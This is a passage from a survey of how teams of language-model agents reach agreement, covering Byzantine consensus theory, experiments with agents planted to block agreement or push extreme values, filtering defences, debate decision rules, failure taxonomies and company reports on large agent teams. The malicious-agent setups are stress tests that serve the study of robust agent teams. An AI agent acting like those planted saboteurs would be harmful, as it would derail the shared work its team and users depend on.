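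Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, list the three guarantees that a classical consensus protocol has to provide:

- **Agreement:** all correct members that decide choose the same value.
- **Validity:** a correct member proposed that value.
- **Termination:** every correct member eventually decides.

A correct member is one that follows the protocol. Some faulty members crash and stop sending messages. Others are Byzantine, meaning they can send anything, including different messages to different members. The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals, some of them traitors, try to agree on a battle plan by messenger.

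Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) that n members can tolerate f Byzantine faults only if n is at least 3f + 1. Tolerating one fault therefore requires at least four members, and tolerating two requires at least seven. If members can sign their messages, 2f + 1 are enough.

A group of three agents cannot tolerate one faulty member. Suppose the accounts agent sends a freight figure to the invoice agent and the payroll agent, which then tell each other what they received. The invoice agent received $2.7 million, but the payroll agent reports $7.2 million. Either the payroll agent is misreporting the figure or the accounts agent sent two different figures. If the payroll agent is at fault, the invoice agent must accept $2.7 million, because a correct agent sent it. If the accounts agent is at fault, the invoice agent receives the same messages,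 so it again accepts $2.7 million. By the same reasoning, the payroll agent accepts $7.2 million, so two correct agents disagree. Lecture notes from Imperial College London give this argument with generals and orders to attack or retreat.

Adding a fourth member, the energy agent, solves the problem. The accounts agent sends its figure to the other three agents. Each of them forwards the figure it received to the other two, then accepts the majority figure among its three reports.

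- If the energy agent is the liar, the invoice and payroll agents each hold two reports of $2.7 million and at most one false one. Both settle on $2.7 million.
- If the accounts agent is the liar, the other three pass on faithfully whatever they received, so all three hold the same reports. If it sent $2.7 million to one and $7.2 million to two, all three settle on $7.2 million. If it sent three different figures, there is no majority, and all three use a default fixed in advance.

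The proof guarantees that the agents will agree, but not that the value they agree on is correct. If an accounts agent misreads the page and sends $7.2 million to everyone, it has still followed the protocol. The others then agree on $7.2 million, and all three guarantees hold.

Classical protocols compare values byte for byte, but *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) points out that language models' proposals do not match this way. These protocols would count "Wages drove the increase" and "the rise came from higher pay" as a disagreement. Many experiments avoid this problem by asking agents to agree on a number or a colour.

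### Settling on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents a task in which no answer was better than another. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, it sent all the others a proposal with a short justification, read theirs, and voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeded if all the honest agents then held the same number and one of them had started with it.

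Only 41.6% of 600 runs without faulty agents succeeded. The success rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B, and it fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Warning agents that malicious agents might be present lowered the success rate of Qwen3-14B groups from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though every agent was honest in both cases.

In most failures, the group ran out of rounds before agreeing. The same was true when the researchers took a group of eight honest agents and added one to four that were instructed to prevent agreement. Even one such agent sharply reduced the success rate, but the groups rarely settled on an invalid number.

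The stopping rule accounts for some of these stalls. A group of eleven or twelve needed eight votes to stop, so if its three or four malicious agents withheld theirs, every honest agent had to vote to stop. The malicious agents had to send everyone the same message, which removes the main difficulty of the Byzantine problem, so the groups failed at an easier problem than the one the theorem covers.

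Without malicious agents, the agents could have agreed after one exchange by following a fixed rule such as "take the lowest starting number". They had instructions to look for the number that most agents were proposing, but there rarely is one when the starting numbers are random. The experiment shows that these two small models often failed to come up with a way to break the tie.

### Removing extreme proposals

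Classical algorithms can supply the missing rule. Anand and Pappas (2026) tested one in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, using 15 honest agents running on Llama 3.2 3B and a varying number of malicious agents that pushed the honest ones towards opposite ends of the range. The group succeeded if all the honest agents ended with the same number, even if none of them had started with it. With 15 honest agents, the 3f + 1 condition holds for up to seven malicious ones.

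The researchers placed a filter between the incoming proposals and the model. If the group expects f malicious agents, the filter sorts the proposals and removes the f lowest and the f highest. Suppose five honest agents propose 18, 20, 21, 23 and 25, and two malicious ones propose 0 and 50. With f = 2, the filter removes 0, 18, 25 and 50 and passes 20, 21 and 23 to the model.

No surviving proposal can be higher than the highest honest one. If one were, the f proposals removed from the top would be at least as high, so f + 1 proposals would have to come from malicious agents, but there are only f such agents. The same argument holds at the lower end. The theorem about such filters also requires a fixed rule for computing each new number from the surviving proposals, whereas here the language model chose the number.

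Without the filter, groups often failed to agree even well inside the safe region. Across runs of 10, 20 and 30 rounds, they agreed in 24 of 30 with no malicious agents, 13 of 30 with two, and none of 30 with six. With the filter, they agreed in almost every run.

The filter also kept working with more than seven malicious agents, where the guarantee no longer applies. This is consistent with the theorem, which implies only that some strategy can defeat a group with that many malicious agents. The malicious agents in the experiment favoured extreme numbers, which the filter is designed to remove. Anand and Pappas warn that a cleverer opponent could propose numbers within the range of the honest agents' numbers.

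The filter produced much of the agreement, and the model contributed little. When the researchers set the filter to remove six proposals from each end, even though no agent was malicious, agreement rose from 60% to 100%. Removing twelve of about fifteen proposals leaves only those closest to the median. Ordinary code can settle an arbitrary choice better than a discussion can. Here, a program that took the median of everyone's proposals would have given all the agents the same number after one exchange.

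The filter helped little when each agent could receive messages from only some of the others. The researchers tested one such network, where agreement is guaranteed in theory with up to four malicious agents. Within that limit, the groups usually agreed even without the filter. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) adapts this family of filters to language-model teams. Each receiver judges how much confidence a message deserves, because a malicious sender could lie about its own confidence.

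Filters of this kind are risky when there is a right answer. If three agents have copied $7.2 million from a shared record and only the invoice agent has worked out the correct figure, $2.7 million, removing one figure from each end discards it.

### Agents that want different outcomes

*Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) describes an experiment in which 36 agents had up to 50 rounds to agree on red or blue. Each agent could see only its neighbours' choices. If all chose the same colour, those that preferred it earned £0.20 and the others £0.15. Otherwise, no agent earned anything. Agents therefore had a reason to hold out for their preferred colour, but failing to agree cost them more than giving in.

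Six open models agreed in 7.6% of their 2,160 games, and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed in 71% of its 180. The difference was even larger in the six set-ups that all seven models played, where the open models agreed in 2 of 1,080 games. The low success rates in the number experiments may therefore be weak evidence about the best current models. Model size alone did not explain the results. When agents could message the whole network, Qwen 2.5 3B agreed in all 30 games and the much larger Qwen 2.5 72B in none.

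The structure of the network could still prevent GPT-5.6 Sol agents from agreeing. When the agents formed nine tight groups of four with few links between the groups, they never agreed without messages and agreed in 18 of 30 games when they could message their neighbours. In two other kinds of network, they agreed in 51 of 60 games without messages and in all 60 with messages.

When agents follow the majority of their neighbours, tightly connected groups can settle on different colours, which prevents overall agreement. An agent surrounded by red neighbours stays red, while another group a few links away stays blue. Most games that had not reached agreement by round 30 never did. GPT-5.6 Sol agents sometimes broke the deadlock because their messages described the choices of agents that the recipient could not see.

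Jones and colleagues also found that games were more likely to end in agreement when agents rarely went against most of their neighbours. Going along with the majority is useful when either colour is acceptable, but on a question with a right answer it would also lead an agent to give up a correct minority view.

### Agreement that does not last

Paxos and Raft, two standard protocols for databases, treat a value as final once a majority of machines has accepted it. A machine has no reason to change a value it has accepted, but a language-model agent may change its answer after reading another agent's reasoning. In an example from Ruan and colleagues, three agents answer 17, 17 and 13. After they exchange reasoning, one of them finds its mistake and the answers become 13, 17 and 13. If the team had stopped at the first majority, it would have returned 17, which was wrong.

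The Aegean protocol waits until a set number of agents (α) have given the same answer for a set number of consecutive rounds (β).

1. The agents elect a leader, and elect another if it stops responding.
2. The leader sends out the task, and each agent answers independently.
3. The leader waits for answers from a quorum, here a majority of the agents, and sends that set of answers to everyone.
4. Each agent reads the set and writes a revised answer.
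5. The leader collects revised answers from a quorum and checks whether at least α of them match.
6. If the same answer has had that support for β rounds in a row, the leader returns it and cancels any agents still working. Otherwise it sends out the new set and repeats from step 4. If a different answer takes the lead, the count starts again at one.

In the example, α and β are both set to 2, and the answer 17 has a count of one after the first round. When 13 replaces 17, the count for 13 is one. If two agents still answer 13 in the next round, the leader returns 13.

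Aegean assumes that faulty agents only stop responding and never send false messages. Under this assumption, it can tolerate the loss of just under half the agents. Any two majorities share at least one member, so a new leader that hears from a majority will always find the latest set of answers that reached a majority.

Ruan and colleagues also prove that the quality of the answers never falls from one round to the next, but the proof assumes that an agent that reads several solutions always produces one at least as good as the best of them. Their own test contradicts this assumption. DeepSeek-R1 solved 70% of 90 competition problems before the exchange. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 3% to 54.4% after reading DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it must still have answered at least 14 problems wrongly after reading a correct solution. In the debate experiments of Choi and colleagues, some agents became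 less accurate as they talked, which is further evidence against the assumption.

The researchers measured Aegean's savings, which do not depend on that proof, against a debate that always waited for every agent and ran for a fixed number of rounds. The times below are for a team of GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Questions | Seconds, fixed rounds | Seconds, Aegean | Tokens, fixed rounds | Tokens, Aegean |
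|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 49.2 | 8.0 | 5,700 | 1,300 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 57.2 | 13.8 | 10,700 | 3,300 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 72.5 | 26.4 | 59,900 | 46,000 |
| Olympiad mathematics (IMO) | 543.6 | 198.8 | 73,800 | 64,800 |

Aegean's accuracy was within 2.5 percentage points of the fixed-round debate's on every problem set. On olympiad problems, Aegean scored 47% and the debate 49.5%. The largest speed-up was 20-fold, with open models under heavy load, where questions queued behind slow agents.

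Aegean reduces time more than tokens, partly because it does not wait for the slowest agent. In another measurement with three models, the fastest needed 5.8 seconds per round of competition mathematics and the slowest needed 371 seconds. A possible drawback is that a model that is usually fast will be in most quorums. On school mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the slowest of three models in only 8% of rounds, so its mistakes would count more often than those of the other two.

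On school mathematics, stopping at the first agreement gave 85% accuracy, while requiring two rounds of agreement gave about 98%. Requiring three or four rounds took longer without improving accuracy. In a team of five working on olympiad problems, requiring three matching answers did as well as requiring four or five.

The comparison omits a single vote on the agents' independent first answers, which takes the least computation and did about as well as debate in experiments by Choi and colleagues. Aegean saves a great deal for a team that has already decided to debate. A stable answer can still be wrong, because two agents with correlated errors may repeat the same mistake for any number of rounds.

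### Majority, unanimity or a judge

The number of matching answers a rule requires determines how often the team errs and how often it fails to decide. The table applies stricter rules to the earlier example of five independent agents, each right 70% of the time.

| Votes required | Right | Wrong | No decision | Right when it decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 83.7% | 16.3% | 0% | 83.7% |
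| Four of five | 52.8% | 3.1% | 44.1% | 94.5% |
| All five | 16.8% | 0.2% | 83.0% | 98.6% |

A strict agreement rule is useful if the team can leave a question open or pass it to a person. If the team must answer, the result depends on how it settles the questions on which it can't agree. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of debates on legal questions, requires unanimity at first but accepts a two-thirds majority when the debate reaches its limit. This prevents a stall, but answers reached by the two-thirds majority deserve less trust than unanimous ones.

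Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared seven decision rules in debates among three agents running on the same Llama 3 model, each with a different expert role. Under the three consensus rules, the debate ended once a majority, a supermajority or all the agents agreed with the current answer. Under the four voting rules, the agents debated for three rounds and then voted. Depending on the rule, they each cast one vote, ranked the answers, divided points among the answers, or approved as many answers as they liked.

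In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, Kaesberg (2024) added a judge, a new agent that read the three final answers and wrote its own. The scores are for the larger model, Llama 3 70B, and the voting average excludes approval voting.

| Questions | One agent | Voting rules | Consensus rules | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 75.5 | 73.8 | 72.7 | 72.2 |
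| Harder knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 60.8 | 54.6 | 57.2 | 58.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 45.9 | 44.6 | 45.2 | 42.9 |
| Reading, some unanswerable (SQuAD 2.0) | 68.0 | 69.9 | 56.4 | 65.7 |
| Several facts combined (StrategyQA) | 78.2 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 82.9 |
| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | 66.8 | 59.6 | 60.9 | 64.2 |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend voting for reasoning tasks and consensus for knowledge tasks, based on their results with the smaller model, Llama 3 8B. With that model, voting did 13.2 points better on reasoning and consensus did 2.8 points better on knowledge. But two thirds of the reasoning gap came from the murder mysteries, where the model failed to follow its instructions in the consensus debates. With the larger model, the gaps shrank to 4.4 and 0.7 points, and consensus did slightly better on the mysteries. A single agent reasoning step by step beat the average of every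 kind of rule on four of the six sets.

The scores are also quite noisy. In a team of three, two agents make up 66.7%, which is enough for both a majority (50%) and a supermajority (66%), so these two rules are probably identical here. Debates ended after almost the same number of rounds under both rules, yet the scores differ by up to 3.9 points.

The large gap on reading questions is less likely to be noise. With the small model, voting did better when the passage contained the answer. Consensus did better when the passage did not, because a false answer could win only if several agents in a row accepted it. The agents also talked for an average of 3.4 rounds under voting and 1.4 under consensus, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how the final decision was made.

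Approval voting failed because the agents were too agreeable. On general-knowledge questions, the small model's agents approved so many answers that 59% of debates ended without a winner. Agreeableness also weakened the other debates, because later agents tended to polish the first agent's answer. When all three agents had to write their own answer first, accuracy on StrategyQA rose by an average of 3.3 points. When they were also limited to seeing the previous round's answers, it rose by 7.4 points. These gains are about as large as most of the differences between decision rules, and they are consistent with the cascade model, which supports having agents answer before they read other agents' answers.

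According to the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a judge makes the final decision in 39.1% of debate systems. In Kaesberg's results, a judge was the best choice on StrategyQA but had no consistent advantage.

A judge's assessment can be more useful when it adds to the vote instead of replacing it. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) had a judge rank eight fixed candidate answers per question and gave the candidate with rank i a weight of (8 − i)ᵗ. If t is 2, ranks start at 0, and the judge places two matching correct answers at the top, their combined weight is 64 + 49 = 113, which is more than the combined weight of 91 for six matching wrong answers below them.

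With t between 2 and 4, this rule was right on about 71% of questions, compared with 64% for a majority vote on the same candidates. The judge recovered correct answers that the majority had outvoted. Simply taking the judge's top choice was less safe. On questions where the majority was right, the majority vote did better than the top choice on 17.6% of questions and worse on 8.7%.

### Measuring agreement and accuracy separately

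All these rules select from answers that the agents have already given. If each agent holds only part of the evidence, those answers may all be wrong. Suppose a warehouse normally needs 10 workers per shift, and four agents each know of a different new contract that requires 2 more. Each agent starts with an estimate of 12, but the right number is 18. Because the agents all agree from the start, a vote, a filter for extreme proposals or a test of stability would still result in 12.

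In *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, Gao (2026) built staffing tasks of this kind and scored agreement and accuracy separately. The agents estimated how many workers three roles would need, over ten rounds, and the median estimate for each role was the team's decision. Gao counted a decision as accurate if it was within one worker of the right number for every role, and counted the agents as agreeing if their estimates for each role differed by no more than one worker. The models were three versions each of GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5.

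In the first task, four agents only had to combine their facts. In the second, six agents also had to notice that two facts described the same contract in different units and that another contract had been cancelled.

| What the agents shared | Accurate | In agreement | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining facts: estimates with explanations | 92.1% | 92.9% | 91.7% |
| Combining facts: estimates only | 3.3% | 8.8% | 3.3% |
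| Reconciling facts: estimates with explanations | 68.3% | 41.7% | 38.3% |
| Reconciling facts: estimates only | 0.8% | 15.8% | 0.4% |

Teams often succeeded when agents explained their estimates, but almost always failed when they didn't. An agent could in principle have inferred a colleague's fact from how far the colleague's estimate was from the normal level, but agents rarely did.

The harder task also showed that agreement and accuracy do not always coincide. With explanations, 30% of runs had an accurate median although the agents still disagreed. With estimates only, 15.4% of runs ended in agreement on a wrong decision. A team that judged success by agreement would have rejected those accurate decisions and accepted the wrong ones. Gao never asked the agents to agree, so their disagreement was not a failure to follow instructions.

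With explanations, Claude Sonnet 5.5 teams were both accurate and in agreement in all 40 runs of the harder task, and Claude Opus 5.5 teams in 38. None of the GPT-5.6 versions did so in more than 5 runs, not even GPT-5.6 Sol, which often reached agreement in the colour game.

Gao's results also make it harder to choose when to stop. When agents only had to combine facts, the share of runs that were both accurate and in agreement rose from 37% after two rounds to 92% after ten, so a limit of two rounds would have lost most of the benefit. On the harder task, 193 runs with explanations reached an accurate decision at some point, but 37 of them lost it at least once, though some of those later recovered it.

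## Evidence from failed runs and from working systems

In most of the experiments so far, researchers designed the task and changed a few features of the team. Traces of failed runs and reports from companies that run large teams of agents can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. They are weaker evidence about causes because several things usually went wrong or changed at the same time.

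### Fourteen types of failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists failure types that several later papers have adopted. It covers existing agent teams such as ChatDev and MetaGPT, whose agents play roles in a software company. Expert annotators read 150 traces without a ready-made list of failures, described what went wrong, and grouped similar problems into types.

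Three annotators then labelled the same small sets of traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa compares the observed rate of agreement, pₒ, with the rate expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

If chance would produce agreement half the time, a kappa of 0.88 means that the annotators agreed 94% of the time.

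The researchers then had OpenAI's o1 model apply the definitions to many more runs, producing 1,642 labelled traces from seven systems. In a test against human labels, the model agreed 94% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.77. Most failure types are absent from most traces, so a judge that usually answers "absent" will often agree with people by chance. The two figures imply a chance agreement of about 74%.

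| Group | Type of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Between agents (32.3%) | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting off the task | 7.4% |
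| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Incorrect check | 9.1% |
| | Missing or incomplete check | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

About a third of the failures are classed as failures between agents, but fewer clearly involve hand-offs. In almost two thirds of that group, an agent drifts off its task or acts against its own reasoning, which an agent working alone can also do. Failing to ask for clarification, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input together account for just under 10% of all failures. Missing, incomplete or incorrect checks account for 17%.

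Withheld information is probably more common than the recorded 0.85%, because an annotator can notice it only if the trace shows that an agent had the information. In one run, an agent in charge of a phone app knew the required username format but did not tell its supervisor. The supervisor never asked, and gave up after several failed logins. Either agent could have prevented this outcome, so the run contains two types of failure: withholding information and not asking for it.

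In a typical verification failure, ChatDev wrote a chess program, and its reviewing agents checked that the code compiled but did not test whether it followed the rules of chess.

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair ChatDev. Clearer role descriptions raised its success rate on a set of programming tasks from 25.0% to 34.4%, and a version with a check against the task's overall goal reached 40.6%. This is better evidence about causes than the labels are, because the researchers changed the system and reran it. But the percentages match 8, 11 and 13 successes out of 32 programs, so chance could account for much of the gain.

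The list also depends on the kind of team studied. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that work for different people and hold private information. It notes that the teams behind the list shared an orchestrator and a workspace, and that three of the types, including repeated steps, do not arise when each agent has its own context.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applied the list to teams that estimate probabilities. In one pipeline, later agents committed to a confident estimate without verifying that the earlier evidence had any substance, a clear case of inadequate checking. Another team's consensus anchored on a midpoint, which did not fit any single type well.

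### From a failure label to a cause

A problem can be common in failed runs without causing them to fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used the same 14 types of problem to label agents' investigations and compared failed runs with successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents repeated steps in 71% of failed runs but in 59% of successful ones. They checked something incorrectly in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

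If half of all runs failed, learning that an agent repeated a step would raise the probability that its run failed from 50% to only 55%, while learning that it made an incorrect check would raise it to over 80%. The gap for incorrect checks was also large with two other models, at 83% against 43% for Kimi K2 and 94% against 50% for GPT-OSS-120B.

Even this gap doesn't prove that better checks would have prevented the failures. If a run includes a check and still ends with a wrong answer, the check didn't stop that answer, so labeling the check as a failure partly repeats the fact that the run failed. An annotator who knows that a run failed may also look harder for mistakes.

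*MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing agent teams, gave three additional judge models the same definitions, the same final responses from the teams, and the same correct answers. The judges still disagreed about why particular runs had failed. Faulty runs often finish without an error message, which leaves a judge with few clues.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected failure logs from 127 agent teams in a dataset called Who&When. Human annotators marked the decisive error in each log, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The best automatic method identified the agent that made this error 53.5% of the time, but the exact step where it occurred only 14.2% of the time.

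Under this definition, the agent that misread the bill would be at fault for the failure in the freight pipeline. But a gate after that agent would also have stopped the error, and adding a gate may be easier than preventing every misreading. The best place for a repair is therefore not always where the earliest mistake occurred.

The definition also requires an annotator to judge from the log whether correcting one step would have made the run succeed, even though later agents might still have made other mistakes. Researchers could test that judgement by correcting the step and rerunning the rest of the task several times.

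### Failed and successful debates

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives a separate list of failures for debates. The researchers had teams of open models answer questions on subjects such as medicine, finance and ethics, and write code. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of these had more than one round of discussion. GPT-5.4-nano summarised each of those 3,211 runs and proposed labels, which the researchers organised under six headings.

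To test the list, three people annotated each of 200 failed debates, at first without seeing the list. Of the errors they described in their own words, 93.4% matched one of its specific labels. The automatic labels also agreed well with the annotators' final labels, scoring 0.91 for the broad headings and 0.84 for the specific labels, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Failures to recover from or correct mistakes appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates. A high figure is expected, because a debate that contains a mistake and ends with a wrong answer has, almost by definition, not recovered. A comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative.

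| Problem | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
| Error in using tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Failed recovery or correction | 37% | 94% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent wrong framing of the question | 8% | 60% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, and 91.2% of the successful ones contained at least one error of some kind. The two groups differed much more in how often agents agreed too early or kept a wrong understanding of the question.

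Part of the difference may come from hindsight. Pitre and colleagues hid the outcome from the model that labelled the successful debates, but they built the list from summaries of how debates had failed. If the labels for the failed debates also came from those summaries, those labels may be biased toward failures of recovery.

Many of the failures appeared in the second round, when agents first read each other's answers. After agreeing too early, agents were 2.8 times as likely to ignore a tool's result, and 1.6 times as likely to ignore a correction, as agents at the same point in debates of similar length. The cascade model predicts this. But agents also ignored evidence before agreeing too early, so the order of events doesn't show which problem caused the other.

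To learn more about causes, the researchers changed one feature of a team at a time and kept the questions the same. Letting agents retrieve documents lowered the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several facts. Increasing the team from three to seven agents did not significantly lower it. The larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but suppressed correct minority answers more often. With a hierarchy, the group's answer changed back and forth less, but the overall failure rate did not fall. Explicit roles had no detectable effect. As in the experiments with planted errors, access to evidence mattered more than the team's structure.

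### A lead agent for web research

Companies that build agent teams have described their designs in detail, including some they abandoned. But these companies sell agents or the models behind them, choose which results to publish, and often change several features at once, so their accounts are better evidence that a problem exists than that a particular change solved it.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes a lead agent that coordinates subagents searching the web in parallel. After reading their findings, it can order more searches.

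In early versions, the lead agent sometimes started fifty subagents for a simple question, and some subagents kept searching for sources that did not exist. Vague instructions also led to duplicated work. When the lead agent asked for research on the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 crisis while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025.

Anthropic responded by having the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on sources and tools, and clear limits. It also added rules for matching the number of subagents to the question's difficulty. For some outputs, subagents could save their full work to files and return only a reference, so the lead agent did not have to restate it.

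On an internal Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4 leading a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 working alone. This gain is relative, so we can't tell from it how often either system was right. The team probably used much more computation. Anthropic estimates that agents use about four times as many tokens as ordinary chats and that teams use about fifteen times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. Token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a benchmark for web research, so the extra computation may explain much of the team's gain.

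Anthropic considered such teams a poor fit for tasks where agents depend on each other or need the same context, including most coding tasks. The research subagents could not coordinate with each other. The lead agent waited for a whole group to finish before continuing, and could not redirect a subagent that had taken a wrong approach.

### Cognition's case for one writer

Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, argued against parallel agents in a post the same month. *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the post, gives the principles that agents should share full traces instead of single messages and that every action contains decisions that may conflict with those of other agents.

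Walden Yan, one of Cognition's founders, made the same case in an interview for jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025). His example is a copy of the game Flappy Bird, with one agent building the background and another building the bird. If the background is in the style of Super Mario and the bird looks and moves differently, both agents have completed their subtasks, but the parts do not fit together. Giving both agents the original request would not prevent this, because neither could see the choices the other was making.

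Cognition recommended a single agent that makes all the decisions in order, with another model to compress its history when a task becomes too long. The Flappy Bird example shows how a conflict can arise but not how often conflicts occur. The agents in the example also cannot see each other's work in progress, so it is stronger evidence against isolated parallel agents than against a team with a shared record.

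By April 2026, Cognition had changed its position and reported that a narrower kind of team works. In such a team, several agents contribute intelligence, but "writes stay single-threaded" so that the agents do not make competing changes to the code.

Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (March 2026) describes a looser arrangement. A main Devin divides a large task among other Devins, each of which works in its own virtual machine and can test its changes before reporting back. Several agents can therefore write code at once, but the main Devin is responsible for monitoring them, resolving conflicts and compiling the results.

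Cognition's review agent found an average of two bugs per pull request (a set of proposed changes to a program), and 58% of the bugs were severe, according to a summary by ZenML, a company that collects case studies of AI systems. These figures show that a reviewer can find errors left in the code, but not how many bugs it missed, how many false alarms it raised, or whether the first agent would have found the same bugs on a second look.

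### Cursor's shared file and its replacement

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, tried to run hundreds of agents on a single project. In a January 2026 post, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how the company changed its design twice.

Cursor at first gave all its agents equal status and had them coordinate through a shared file. Each agent read what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. To stop two agents from taking the same task, Cursor used a lock, which only one agent could hold at a time. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and some changed the file without it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three.

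A simple bound explains why waiting can slow a team so much. If each agent needs the lock for a fraction s of the time a task takes, a team can complete tasks at most 1/s times as fast as one agent. A speed equal to that of two or three agents would mean that each agent needed the lock for a third to a half of each task, and adding more agents would only lengthen the queue.

Cursor next removed the lock. Any agent could write to the file, but the write failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but no agent took responsibility for hard problems. The agents made small, safe changes instead, and work continued for long periods without progress.

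The third design separated planning from work. Planners explored the code, created tasks, and could start other planners for particular areas. Each worker completed its assigned task without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue, and each new cycle began with fresh context. Cursor also tried an integrator, which checked quality and resolved conflicts, but removed it because it caused more delays than it prevented.

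With this arrangement, agents spent about a week writing a web browser and produced over a million lines of code. In another project, they spent more than three weeks moving Cursor's code from one software framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The new code passed early automatic checks, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review. Lin reports how much code the agents wrote but does not give an error rate for either project.

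The third design changed who chose the tasks, what each worker had to know and how often agents started fresh. Lin also considered the prompts more important than the models or the software around them. The trials therefore can't show which change helped most. They also don't show that sharing information was the problem, because hundreds of workers still added code to the same branch, or line of development, though they no longer had to agree among themselves who would do what.

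Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases*, a summary of a later Cursor post, reports that Cursor went on to run thousands of agents in parallel on the browser. A single agent had failed because the task was too large.

### Sixteen agents and one compiler

In February 2026, Carlini reported much better results with locks. The sixteen agents building a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions, had no orchestrator and could not message each other. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file named after the task to the shared repository. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control software made the second choose another. Each task had its own lock, so agents did not have to wait for a single file, which may be why this system avoided the queue in Cursor's system.

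The agents worked well in parallel while the compiler was failing many separate tests, because each could fix a different failure. They got stuck when they began to compile the Linux kernel, because every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' changes. Having sixteen agents gave no advantage, although they all had access to the same code.

Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, as a source of correct results. A test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel failed to work, the fault had to involve the files the new compiler had compiled. Suppose the new compiler mishandles twenty files and each agent tests it on a random 5% of all files. Each agent will get one of those twenty on average, and two agents will rarely get the same one.

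Near the end of the project, agents often broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini therefore required new changes to pass stricter automatic tests, so that they could not break existing code. Carlini also kept the test output short so that it would not fill the agents' context, and told them to keep progress files for later agents.

The project took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler could build Linux for three types of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. But it relied on GCC for one part of booting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it compiled ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all optimisations turned off.

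Carlini works for Anthropic, which sells the model, but the code is public. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, the compiler expert who created LLVM and Swift, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Carlini does not report a run in which one agent had the same budget, so the project does not show how much using a team helped. The agents also had extensive tests and a correct compiler for comparison, neither of which would be available to a team trying to explain a company's rising costs.

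### Ten to eighty agents building a game

Unlike the agents in Anthropic's flaw search, the agents in another test, published in August 2026, needed each other's results. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each team had a forum and a code repository.

Anthropic measured how many of the agents' pull requests were merged into the main program and how much agents worked on the same files. An agent's score on the second measure is the average share of each of its files that other agents wrote, with more weight given to files the agent mostly wrote itself. If an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, its score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18.

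| Model | Proposed changes merged | Work on shared files |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few | Agents changed the same files, often in conflicting ways |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Agents mostly kept to their own files |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

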